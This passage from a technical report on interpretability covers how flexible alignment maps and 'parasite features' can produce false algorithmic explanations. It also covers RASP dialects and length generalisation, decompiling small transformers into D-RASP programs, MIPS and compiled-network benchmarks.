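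The proof uses the fact that there are far more real numbers than inputs, so a single coordinate can hold a number that identifies the entire input. The proof constructs a φ that puts such a number in every coordinate. The coordinate for L then determines L, because the entire input determines whether its first two items are equal.

Suppose the base has serial number 17 and the source has serial number 42. Before the swap, the list reads 17, 17, 17 and so on. φ⁻¹ turns this back into the base's normal activation, and the network gives its usual output. After the swap, the list reads 42, 17, 17 and so on. No input produces this list, so the proof can define φ⁻¹ to map it to any unused activation. If the algorithm would output "yes" with L from input 42 and everything else from input 17, φ⁻¹ maps the list to an unused activation that makes the network output "yes". The third assumption guarantees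 that such activations exist, and there are enough of them for every possible combination.

In this construction, φ carries out the whole algorithm. The network only has to turn a suitable activation into an answer, which it could do regardless of the method it normally used. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, because φ has a separate entry for each combination of inputs, like a model that has memorised its training examples. Written out, φ would be vastly longer than the algorithm, but its length does not affect IIA. The theorem also does not guarantee that a search could learn φ from a limited number of examples, or that a learned φ would work on new ones.

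### What searches find in trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on hierarchical equality, and it was more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the IIA of the algorithm with variables L and R fell substantially at the third layer, which suggested that L and R are present in the earlier layers and that the network has combined them by the third. Non-linear maps removed this evidence because their IIA was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random parameters.

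A third algorithm copies the first item into a variable and does everything else in one final step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on them. With 1.28 million examples, it never exceeded 55%, even on the training examples, apparently because the map was too small to memorise that many.

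In these experiments nobody knew which algorithm the network really used. Sutter and colleagues removed that uncertainty with a different task and networks that they trained to follow a chosen algorithm. The input has three pairs of items. If P, Q and S mean that the first, middle and last pairs are equal, two algorithms give the correct answer:

(P AND Q) OR (Q AND S)

Q AND (P OR S)

They trained one network to hold the values of (P AND Q) and (Q AND S) in its second layer. At that layer, linear maps gave the correct algorithm a perfect score and the other algorithm about 75%. They trained another network to hold Q and (P OR S), and linear maps gave the correct algorithm a perfect score and the other about 65%. With non-linear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same on both networks.

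Here the test with the narrower language identified the correct algorithm, while the broader language was too flexible to distinguish it from incorrect ones. But the training favoured the narrower language, because it forced each variable into a fixed group of neurons, as identity and linear maps assume. A network that encoded Q non-linearly could have failed the linear test for the algorithm it was using. Something like this may have happened when Sutter and colleagues trained networks on the same task without imposing an algorithm. In the last two layers, the linear score for the (P AND Q) OR (Q AND S) algorithm rose early in training and then fell, while the non-linear score stayed near perfect. They suggest that the networks may have moved from a linear encoding to a non-linear one, but IIA cannot distinguish this from the possibility that the networks stopped using the algorithm and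 the non-linear map made up for it.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on indirect object identification, in which a model reads about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. It answered with the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA.

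The experiments used four models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, IIA was near perfect for untrained models of every size, and for the two smallest models it was lower after training than before. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model cannot solve it, but its activations contain enough information about the sentence for a powerful map to compute the answer and write it back in a form that produces the right name.

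These maps were tested on new sentences, so they had not just memorised whole examples as the map in the proof does. But the same names appeared in the sentences used to train and test the maps. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained version, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model must therefore have depended on particular names, whereas the trained model had some representation of name order that also worked for new names.

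### Parasite features

The maps in the untrained models were flexible enough to learn much of the task themselves. A linear map is far more limited, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that it can also create a false match. They began with a rule that no competent model of English would follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Under this rule, "the man next to the counter" is followed by "is", and "the woman next to the counter" by "are".

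Imagine a language model that handles verbs correctly. One direction in its activations, *n*, controls the verb, which is singular when *n* is negative and plural when *n* is positive. Now add a neuron *g* that equals −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model does. A researcher could nevertheless choose this linear map:

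φ(*g*, *n*) = (*g*, *n* − 2*g*)

In this example, the first coordinate stands for gender, and *n* is −2 for both sentences because both subjects are singular. The man's activation is (−1, −2), which φ maps to (−1, 0). The woman's is (1, −2), which φ maps to (1, −4). Replacing the man's first mapped coordinate with the woman's gives (1, 0), which φ⁻¹ maps to (1, 2). Now *n* is positive, so the model writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb, but the only connection between them is the term 2*g* in the researcher's map φ.

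Any linear map that swaps one coordinate works in the same general way:

new activation = *h*_b + (*r* · (*h*_s − *h*_b)) *w*

The direction *r* determines which difference between the two inputs the intervention reads, and *w* determines where it writes the result. In the example, *r* reads gender and *w* changes both gender and verb number. A rotation must read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify a small difference. The best rotation here would use a direction halfway between *g* and *n*, which would move *n* from −2 to −1 and leave the verb singular. If the gap between masculine and feminine were larger, a rotation could also succeed.

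Sutter and colleagues call the direction that separates the inputs discriminative, and the direction that changes the output steering. A parasite feature is a link, created by the alignment map, between a discriminative direction and a steering direction that operate independently in the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a link whenever both directions exist and the inputs form tight enough groups. The groups must be tight because a swap between two sentences about men should not change the verb. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

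Their definition of "independently" is informal. They suggest that in most cases it should be enough for the properties to be unrelated in the training data, as a subject's gender and a verb's number are in English, or for movement along the discriminative direction to leave the boundary between outputs unchanged. Some pairs of properties will be hard to classify, so it may not always be clear whether a feature is parasitic.

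#### Gender and verb number in real models

Ordinary language models may have directions that happen to separate sentences by gender, even though they have no disconnected gender neuron. Sutter and colleagues searched for the gender rule with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated the whole activation and then applied a linear transformation to two of its coordinates.

These maps had strong effects in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the intervention raised the odds of the verb form predicted by the false rule about 17-fold, compared with about 8-fold for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation (about 13-fold) did about as well as the best of the more flexible maps (about 12-fold). Sutter and colleagues do not settle why, but it may be that rotations also find parasite features in that model.

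Nobody is likely to believe the gender rule, and it is easy to refute, because without any intervention these models write "is" after "the woman". A parasite feature is more dangerous when the algorithm sounds plausible and gives the same answers as the model.

#### A false carry in two-digit addition

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that it uses the method people learn at school, with a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If so, copying the carry variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

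Earlier work had failed to find this variable with rotations. Sutter and colleagues found that their slightly more flexible maps could produce the predicted changes on sums held out of the search. They gave three reasons to doubt that these maps had discovered the variable, though this result alone would suggest that finding it had required a better alignment map.

The same method worked for algorithms that make no sense. Sutter and colleagues trained maps so that swapping the carry would change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Every map was at least 96.6% accurate. If a search can just as easily find a map where the carry changes the answer by 3, finding one where it changes the answer by 10 is weak evidence about how the model adds.

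Sutter and colleagues also deleted the two-dimensional plane of the activation where the map had located the supposed carry variable. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left an average accuracy of 99.12%. It seems that researchers can change the answer through this plane even though the model doesn't rely on it to compute the answer. This evidence is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

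The third reason is that sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. Sutter and colleagues found this by moving activations to many points in the plane and recording how the answer changed. For comparison, they ran the same test on real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. There, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, so a single direction could both separate the inputs and control the output.

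In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion, in which an intervention combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Others replied that using such directions does not by itself make an explanation false. A parasite feature can instead involve a direction that the model uses all the time, such as the one for verb number. The altered activation may therefore look like one that the model produces on other inputs, so a check for unusual activations could miss the problem.

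### Limiting the map, testing it harder or accepting several explanations

Sutter and colleagues (2025) advise using linear maps when researchers have reason to believe that a network stores the relevant variables linearly. This rules out the most flexible maps, but the results then depend on an assumption that the same experiment cannot easily test. It also does not protect against a linear parasite feature.

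A less rigid option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Under a description-length measure, the bits needed to state φ would count as part of the explanation. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof would then need far too many bits, because it contains an entry for every combination of inputs. Their experiments suggest that a map's complexity is informative, since the simplest map that worked became simpler as the model learned the task. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer non-linear map achieved near-perfect IIA at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and linear maps only approached it in the fully trained model.

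It is hard to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, small models that learn to predict a property from a network's activations. A complex probe can learn to compute the property itself, even if the network never does. Researchers tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved. A complexity penalty would also do little to exclude parasite features. The false carry needed only one extra linear transformation of two coordinates, which adds little complexity by any reasonable measure.

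Another response is to require that the match hold on new kinds of input. *Parasite Features* cites Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, who base an account of computational explanation on causal abstraction, among the researchers who put robustness and generalisation first. The experiment with new names supports this requirement, since it separated a trained model from an untrained one when other tests had not. But parasite features can generalise too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map on Llama so that the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, would control whether the model judged its sentiment positive or negative. When they tested the map on nouns and adjectives absent from training, swapping the topic still made the target judgement about 37 times more probable relative to the other. New vocabulary can expose a map that has memorised particular words, but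 food and entertainment remain easy to separate when the words change.

Controls made the false carry easier to expose. Researchers can check whether their method also finds algorithms the network almost certainly does not use, and whether the network still works without the part the map identifies. These checks require more judgement than a single score, because someone has to decide which algorithms are implausible enough to serve as controls.

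Méloux and colleagues discuss a more permissive answer, which is to accept more than one explanation. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict the network's behaviour or change it as they intend, so all 159 mappings for exclusive-or might be acceptable. Those who think that understanding requires a unique explanation would need stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence for the same explanation.

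Accepting several explanations is easier if some of them are the same explanation in different notation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies which changes are only changes of notation for explanations that assign one block of coordinates to each variable. Every explanation based on those blocks stays valid if researchers rewrite the numbers inside a block in any reversible way, or move coordinates to new positions, as long as they keep track of which coordinates belong to which variable. Any other change makes at least one of the explanations invalid.

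Exclusive-or (XOR) provides a simple example of a change that does not preserve the explanation. Suppose two variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, are each 0 or 1, and we replace them with *Y*₁ = *X*₁ XOR *X*₂ and *Y*₂ = *X*₂. No information is lost, because *X*₁ equals *Y*₁ XOR *Y*₂. But setting *X*₁ to 0 now requires copying the current value of *Y*₂ into *Y*₁, rather than setting one variable to a fixed value. *X*₁ also depends on both new variables, so it has no block of its own. Zaghw and colleagues' result can therefore identify explanations that differ only in notation, but it requires the blocks to be specified in advance and cannot show which blocks a network uses.

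The pragmatic view also doesn't specify what an explanation has to predict. Intervening on the false carry in Llama reliably changes an answer by 10, which is useful to someone who only wants to control the output. But the false carry would mislead someone who wanted to know what happens when that part of the activation is missing, because the model still adds almost as well without it. Rotations fail to find a carry, but Llama might store one non-linearly, so a researcher who allowed only rotations could miss it. Allowing slightly more flexible maps would reveal a carry that the model does not appear to use.

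## Extracting programs from small trained networks

Program extraction turns a trained network's parameters into a program, so researchers don't have to think of an algorithm and write it down first, as they do when testing one by swapping activations. They still have to choose a programming language, and when extraction fails, it is hard to tell whether the language, the search or the network is responsible.

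### How a RASP program works

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the original version of RASP. Every value in a RASP program is a list with one entry for each input position. A program starts with two lists, `tokens` and `indices` (the position numbers 0, 1, 2, ...), and makes new lists from them. Element-wise operations calculate each new entry from entries at the same position, as an MLP does. `select` and `aggregate` together move information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` marks every pair of positions that meets a condition, and `aggregate` averages, for each position, the values at the positions paired with it.

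The following lines, adapted from a program by Weiss and colleagues, track whether brackets match:

```
so_far  = select(indices, indices, <=)
opens   = aggregate(so_far, 1 if tokens == "(" else 0)
closes  = aggregate(so_far, 1 if tokens == ")" else 0)
balance = opens - closes
```

For each position, the first line marks that position and all earlier ones. The next two lines average over the marked positions, which gives the share of opening and closing brackets so far. For the input `(())`, the lists are:

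| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | ( | ( | ) | ) |
| `opens` | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| `closes` | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| `balance` | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The brackets match if the balance never drops below zero and is zero at the end. The string `())(` ends at zero but doesn't match, because its balance is −1/3 at the third bracket. Checking the list for a negative value takes another select and aggregate, and therefore a second layer. The full program by Weiss and colleagues, which handles two kinds of bracket independently, needs two layers and three attention heads in total.

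RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It also compares positions only in pairs, as attention does. Its element-wise operations are almost unrestricted, since a large enough MLP can approximate nearly any function.

A transformer could be capable of implementing a RASP program but not learn it in training. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to count how many different tokens appear as often as the current one. It reached 99.9% accuracy with the attention patterns their program predicts, but they had trained it to reproduce those patterns as well as the answers. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the match between RASP programs and trained transformers varied across their tasks and was only partial for string reversal.

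### What the dialects can express

Theorists have since defined several dialects of RASP. In B-RASP, every value is true or false, and an attention step reads a single position, such as the most recent one that meets a condition. A B-RASP program cannot determine whether a string contains more 0s than 1s, because that requires information from an unlimited number of positions.

C-RASP can count the positions so far that meet a condition, add or subtract counts, and compare them. This is enough to find the more common of two symbols or to match brackets. According to *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), C-RASP can express everything that an idealised transformer with finite precision can, but nothing beyond what one with infinite precision can.

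*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved that C-RASP cannot compute parity, copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of any length, even with some information about positions. It also cannot check whether the most recent symbol other than *e* is *b*. This is a simple version of the flip-flop task, in which a network has to remember the last value written to memory. B-RASP can do it in one attention step, by reading the most recent symbol that is not *e*. Neither dialect is simply stronger than the other, though, because C-RASP can count easily and B-RASP cannot count at all.

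D-RASP stays closer to real transformers, with real-valued variables and attention steps that take weighted averages. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) designed it for extraction in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They proved that with rounded values, no positional information and suitably restricted weights, D-RASP expresses exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

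### The length-generalisation conjecture

Only some transformers trained on short inputs also work on longer ones. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a dialect of RASP that restricts arithmetic on positions. If training favours simple solutions, and the simplest solution for short inputs is a program that works at any length, the network should also handle longer inputs.

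Huang, Yang and colleagues made the conjecture precise by replacing RASP-L, which nobody had fully defined, with C-RASP and limited information about positions. They proved that a C-RASP program guarantees generalisation under an idealised form of training. For each length *n*, this training finds a transformer that is correct on every input up to length *n*/2 and close to the simplest that is, measured by layers, heads, precision and parameter sizes. If a C-RASP program solves the task, only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be candidates. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so training on long enough inputs rules out all the wrong ones.

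They also explained why copying falls outside the guarantee. Suppose an input has 2*N* symbols. In a transformer that meets their conditions, the outputs for the second half depend on only about log *N* bits from the first half, which is roughly enough to record a few counts up to *N*. Copying an arbitrary string requires information about every symbol, so no single transformer of this kind can do it for every length.

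Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with finite memory can recognise) and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) applies the same approach to planning and predicts failure for tasks that contain parity or flip-flop as a special case. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP the standard formalism for studying this kind of transformer, though C-RASP's guarantees still depend on the idealised training.

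Changing how a language combines operations can change the predictions drawn from it. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives programs for copying, parity and addition in a version of RASP-L that can repeat a block of steps. Transformers that repeat their layers in the same way generalised better to longer inputs on these tasks than the alternatives tested.

The length of a program also matters. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider parity for strings with at most *k* copies of the letter *a*. C-RASP can express this by listing the allowed counts 0, 2, 4 and so on up to *k*, so the conjecture predicts that transformers will generalise to longer strings, but they fail to do so even when *k* is only 50.

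Zetzsche and colleagues resolve the conflict with a bound on the number of training examples sufficient for generalisation, which grows exponentially with program length. The bound applies to two restricted versions of C-RASP, since no such bound is computable for the whole language. The length of the program for limited parity grows as a power of *k*, so its bound is exponential in *k*. A program for "more than *k* copies of *a*" only has to encode *k*, which takes about log *k* bits, so its bound is far smaller. Transformers generalised much better on this second task. The bound is an upper limit, so parity may need fewer examples, but it suggests that description length in a RASP dialect predicts generalisation better than expressibility alone.

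### Translating a transformer into D-RASP

These results concern which tasks have programs, but a transformer could generalise without using the program theorists have in mind. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues translated the parameters of trained networks into D-RASP and then simplified the result to find out what the networks do.

The translation starts with one variable for the token at each position and another for the position itself. A transformer adds these together in its activations, along with the output of every layer. The D-RASP program instead keeps a separate variable for each route information can take to a layer. A head in the first layer becomes four `select` operations, because the attending position and the attended position can each contribute either a token or a location. It also needs two `aggregate` operations, one to gather tokens and one for locations. MLPs become element-wise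 operations, and `project` operations at the end convert each variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

Every activation is a fixed linear combination of these variables, with coefficients that come from the network's own parameters. The alignment map therefore comes from the network itself, whereas the map for the false carry in Llama came from a search for a proposed algorithm. The entries of most variables also correspond to particular tokens or positions, so people can read them directly.

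The translation is exact only if layer normalisation behaves linearly. This step, which occurs throughout a transformer, subtracts an activation's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

(*x* − mean) / standard deviation × *γ* + *β*

Dividing by the standard deviation is not linear, because the standard deviation differs from input to input. Huang and colleagues assume that multiplying by a constant instead would not noticeably change the network's output. They cite earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned language models to meet this assumption with little loss of performance.

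An exact translation of a transformer into a program can be very long. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten once the MLPs are split by input, and the number of select operations grows with the square of the number of variables. The translation of one four-layer transformer of this kind was 16,201,616 lines long.

Huang and colleagues shorten the programs by pruning them in stages, without ever writing out the full version. They use gradient descent to choose which connections to cut and which constant replaces each missing signal, balancing the number of connections against the change in the network's output. They also try to split each MLP into functions of a single variable.

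Next, the method replaces the remaining operations with primitives from a fixed library where possible. The primitives for select operations include "same token" and "one position earlier". Those for element-wise operations include leaving the input unchanged and keeping only its largest entry. If no primitive fits, the method simplifies the original table of numbers as far as it can, or shows how an element-wise operation responds to sample inputs.

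An extraction counts as successful if the program's predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs up to length 150. An input matches only if the predictions agree at every position scored during training. If several programs pass, the researchers keep the shortest.

The 90% threshold tests whether the remaining parts are enough to reproduce the network's answers. It is weaker than Bushnaq and colleagues' test, which required that any combination of the supposedly unnecessary parts be removable. The replacement constants are also trained to preserve the output, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

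### The extracted programs

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They tried many settings and kept the model that generalised best on each task.

| Tasks | Generalised, program extracted | Generalised, no program | Did not generalise, no program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The 16-million-line program came from a network trained to find the most frequent letter in a string. It shrank to three lines, which compute each letter's share of the string, use the shares as scores and pick the letter with the highest score. The program from a one-layer network trained on the same task shrank from 56 lines to the same three.

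#### Copying

One network learned to copy lists in which no item appears twice. Without the special handling of markers for the start and end of the list, its program is roughly:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
scores = project(inp=a2, op=(inp == out))
```

Here `q` is the position that attends and `k` is the position it attends to. Suppose the list is 7, 3, 9 and the network has already written 7. The first two lines store the previous token at every position, so the position of 3 in the original list holds a 7. The next two lines search for a position whose stored token matches the current token, 7, and fetch that position's own token, which is 3. The last line makes 3 the prediction. This is the induction mechanism from the first section, and the library contained every operation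 it needed.

#### Sorting

Another network sorted whole numbers. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, it should write 4, 9, 10, 15 and then an end marker. Its program has one select operation, whose table gives the largest weights to numbers slightly above the current one. After writing 9, the network therefore attends most strongly to 10. An element-wise operation then keeps only the strongest candidate. After 15, no larger number remains, so attention spreads out, and the same operation turns this diffuse input into an end marker.

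The library had no primitive for "slightly larger than". It had one for keeping the largest entry, but the method could not substitute it here, perhaps because the network's version also produces the end marker. The program was still readable because the rows and columns of its table stand for numbers, so a person looking at it can recognise the rule. But the extraction method did not state that rule, and the table has more than 22,000 entries. A language with "next larger number" as a primitive could express the table in a few words.

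#### Brackets

The network for D4, which consists of matching brackets nested at most four deep, used a method close to the RASP program above. It averages over all positions so far to find the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. There is always exactly one start marker, so its share serves as a unit of measurement. Another opening bracket is allowed only if

opening − closing < 4 × start markers

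The networks for depths 2 and 12 used more complicated versions, which gave opening and closing brackets different weights.

#### How much the library contributed

Across all the extracted programs, library primitives replaced only 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of MLP operations. A gap in the library therefore seldom prevented an extraction, but it left more work for human readers. Substituting primitives could also make a program less faithful to the network. Agreement with the network fell from 94% to 86% in one program for counting upwards, and from 92% to 80% in another that found the majority symbol in three interleaved strings, leaving both below the 90% threshold.

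The form of the explanation language also affects how many different mechanisms researchers count. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent letter, changing only the random seed. Pruning produced seven different circuit diagrams, but all ten networks yielded the same D-RASP program, because a D-RASP program does not depend on which head performs an operation.

One network copied lists with repeated items but no repeated pairs. Late in training, it matched the current and previous tokens with two separate select operations. By the end, an MLP was combining three tokens into a single variable. Accuracy hardly changed, so testing accuracy alone would have missed this.

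### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues call their method's failures on networks that don't generalise "an interesting scientific insight about transformers" rather than a weakness of the method, because such networks probably have no short program to find. However, a failed extraction could also mean that the language cannot express the program briefly, that the search missed it, or that the assumption about layer normalisation was false.

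The main results don't distinguish between these explanations, because all eleven failures have the same immediate cause. Once the researchers replaced layer normalisation with a linear step, no pruned version of any of these networks reached 90% agreement with the original. The eleven include all six networks that failed to generalise and five that did generalise.

D3, the language of brackets nested at most three deep, is a clear case of a broken assumption. The network was 100% accurate at every length tested, and the researchers extracted programs for depths 2, 4 and 12. Changing the 4 in the D4 program to a 3 would give a short D-RASP program for D3. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) also gives a C-RASP program for D4. D-RASP was therefore adequate for the task, though this network may have solved it differently, by relying on layer normalisation.

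The flip-flop task raises more doubt about C-RASP as an explanation language. The network again had perfect accuracy up to length 150, although C-RASP has no program for the task and the 2024 experiments had found that transformers fail on it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test inputs may have been too easy, and note that the failure to extract a program agrees with the theory. But the network must have used some method to get those inputs right. If it looked for the most recent relevant symbol, B-RASP could describe the method in one step.

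The search can also miss a program. For brackets nested up to 12 deep, agreement was slightly below 90% after the first stage of pruning and rose above 90% only in a later stage, so Huang and colleagues would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after the first. They also trained ten networks to copy lists with no repeated pairs. All ten generalised, but the search found programs for only seven.

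Their explanation is most plausible for parity, addition and copying with repeats. C-RASP has no programs for these tasks, and the networks did not learn methods that worked on long inputs. A short Python program for addition would describe the task but not the addition network, which was only 50% accurate even at the lengths it was trained on.

Even so, a network that fails on long inputs may have a simple method for short ones. Huang and colleagues examined six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but did badly on longer inputs. When they required a match only up to length 50, they extracted programs from three of them. Layer normalisation mattered in those three networks only on longer inputs. The experiments with different seeds also produced at least three programs from networks that had not generalised.

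Another check supports Huang and colleagues more directly. They restored the original layer normalisation to the networks that had failed and pruned the connections between whole heads and MLPs. Most still needed many connections, so layer normalisation was not the only obstacle. But most of the networks that had generalised without yielding a program also needed many connections. The number of connections also depends on the choice of parts, because a mechanism that is compact when described using other parts may need many connections between heads and MLPs.

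A successful extraction is much more informative than a failed one because it produces a program that anyone can run and compare with the network. A failure shows only that one procedure, with one language and one assumption, did not find a close enough program.

### Networks that suit the language

Other researchers make extraction easier by choosing or designing networks that fit their language. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS for recurrent networks, which process an input one item at a time and update a list of numbers called the hidden state. MIPS assumes that the hidden states form clusters that stand for combinations of bits, or lie on a grid of whole numbers. It works in four steps:

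1. Train progressively larger networks until one solves the task perfectly, then search for the smallest that does.
2. Rewrite the network's parameters in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. Convert the hidden states to bits or whole numbers, and tabulate how each state leads to the next.
4. Find short formulas that reproduce the tables, and insert them into a Python program.

In a recurrent network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to the four combinations of an output bit and a carry bit. The evidence for this carry is stronger than the evidence for the false one in Llama, because a recurrent network stores all its information about earlier digits in its hidden state, so the carry has to be stored there.

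To choose its alignment map, MIPS tries every way of assigning bit patterns to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest Python program. There are 24 ways for two bits but about 21 trillion for four, so an exhaustive search is practical only for very small states. A second vocabulary for formulas is also useful. MIPS can write any Boolean function as an OR of ANDs, but if the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also tries a formula based on how many are on. For the parity of ten bits, that replaces 512 cases with a check for whether the sum is odd.

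Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and found a fully correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that wrote programs from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 tasks but failed 13 that MIPS solved. The 30 tasks that MIPS failed are easier to interpret than the failures in D-RASP, because Michaud and colleagues wrote every task themselves and discarded any that their networks could not learn perfectly. A readable rule therefore existed for each task, and the network gave the right answers. MIPS failed either because the network did not store its states as bits or whole numbers, or because a later step missed the formula.

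A stricter approach builds the explanation language into the network before training. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design, Transformer Programs, in which training pushes a modified transformer towards discrete choices. Each trained network translates directly into a program, but the program's variables can usually take only a limited set of values.

Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to continuous numbers in their Discrete Transformer. Each variable is a single number, and the model stores each new result separately instead of adding it to earlier ones. By the end of training, each attention head copies one value from one position, and each small MLP usually combines two values. To write the program, the researchers check whether each head reads from a fixed distance back or selects the largest or smallest value in a recent window. A separate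 search finds formulas for the MLPs. Some heads fitted neither pattern, but they did not affect the final program's logic.

The Discrete Transformer performed about as well as MIPS on the tasks that both can handle. When Zhang and colleagues changed the constraints on its architecture, training produced different programs for the same task. The language in this design therefore affects which mechanism the network learns as well as how researchers describe it. Its programs are easier to extract than those from Huang and colleagues' method, but they are weak evidence about what an ordinary transformer would learn. Huang and colleagues' method works on transformers that nobody designed to be readable. The Python programs discussed later in this report must describe attention heads in full-size language models, which learned many tasks at once.

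### Compiled networks as benchmarks

An interpretability method is easiest to evaluate on a network whose mechanism is already known. *Tracr* (2023) provides such networks by compiling RASP programs into transformer parameters. Several groups have trained systems to reverse this compilation and recover the original programs.

These benchmarks probably favour methods that use RASP. A compiled network certainly has a RASP program, and its parts already correspond to RASP operations, so most of the reasons for failure described above do not apply. The main remaining difficulty is finding the program. A method that uses feature dictionaries could describe the same network accurately and still score badly if only the original program counts as correct. Sutter and colleagues' experiments with imposed algorithms had a similar bias towards linear alignment maps.

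A benchmark can reduce this bias by scoring something other than the recovered program. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. For each algorithm, they generated 100 networks with different architectures and parameters. They then judged whether two networks share an algorithm by comparing the networks' activations, without naming the algorithm in any language.

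Different sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting. Sun and Toneva also tested ordinary language models on indirect object identification, the task of naming a recipient. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this task. Similarity averaged 0.13 between the two families, but 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The method therefore also works on networks that did not come from RASP, although the circuits from earlier studies are a less certain reference than a compiled program.

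Even with ordinary trained networks, researchers can favour a language by choosing tasks with it in mind. Huang and colleagues took most of their algorithmic tasks from studies of RASP and length generalisation, and they extracted programs for all eight tasks on which networks generalised. They took their formal languages from a 2020 collection that predates RASP, and extracted programs for only 9 of 14. The two sets differ in other ways and the numbers are small, so the choice of tasks may not explain the gap. A direct test would compile the same algorithms into networks from two unrelated languages and check whether each extraction method works better on networks compiled from its own language, but none of these studies did this.

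## Networks explained twice in different vocabularies

For several networks, different groups of researchers have given explanations in different terms. Because the network is the same, or nearly so, comparing the explanations can reveal what one set of terms had hidden. In the clearest case, one change of labels made a representation that had looked complicated look simple.

### Othello: black and white, or mine and theirs

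In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of squares such as "E3", without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

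To test whether the network represented the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, not much better than the 27–29% they had on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe had error rates of at least 25%, so it was not simply computing the board itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation seemed to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

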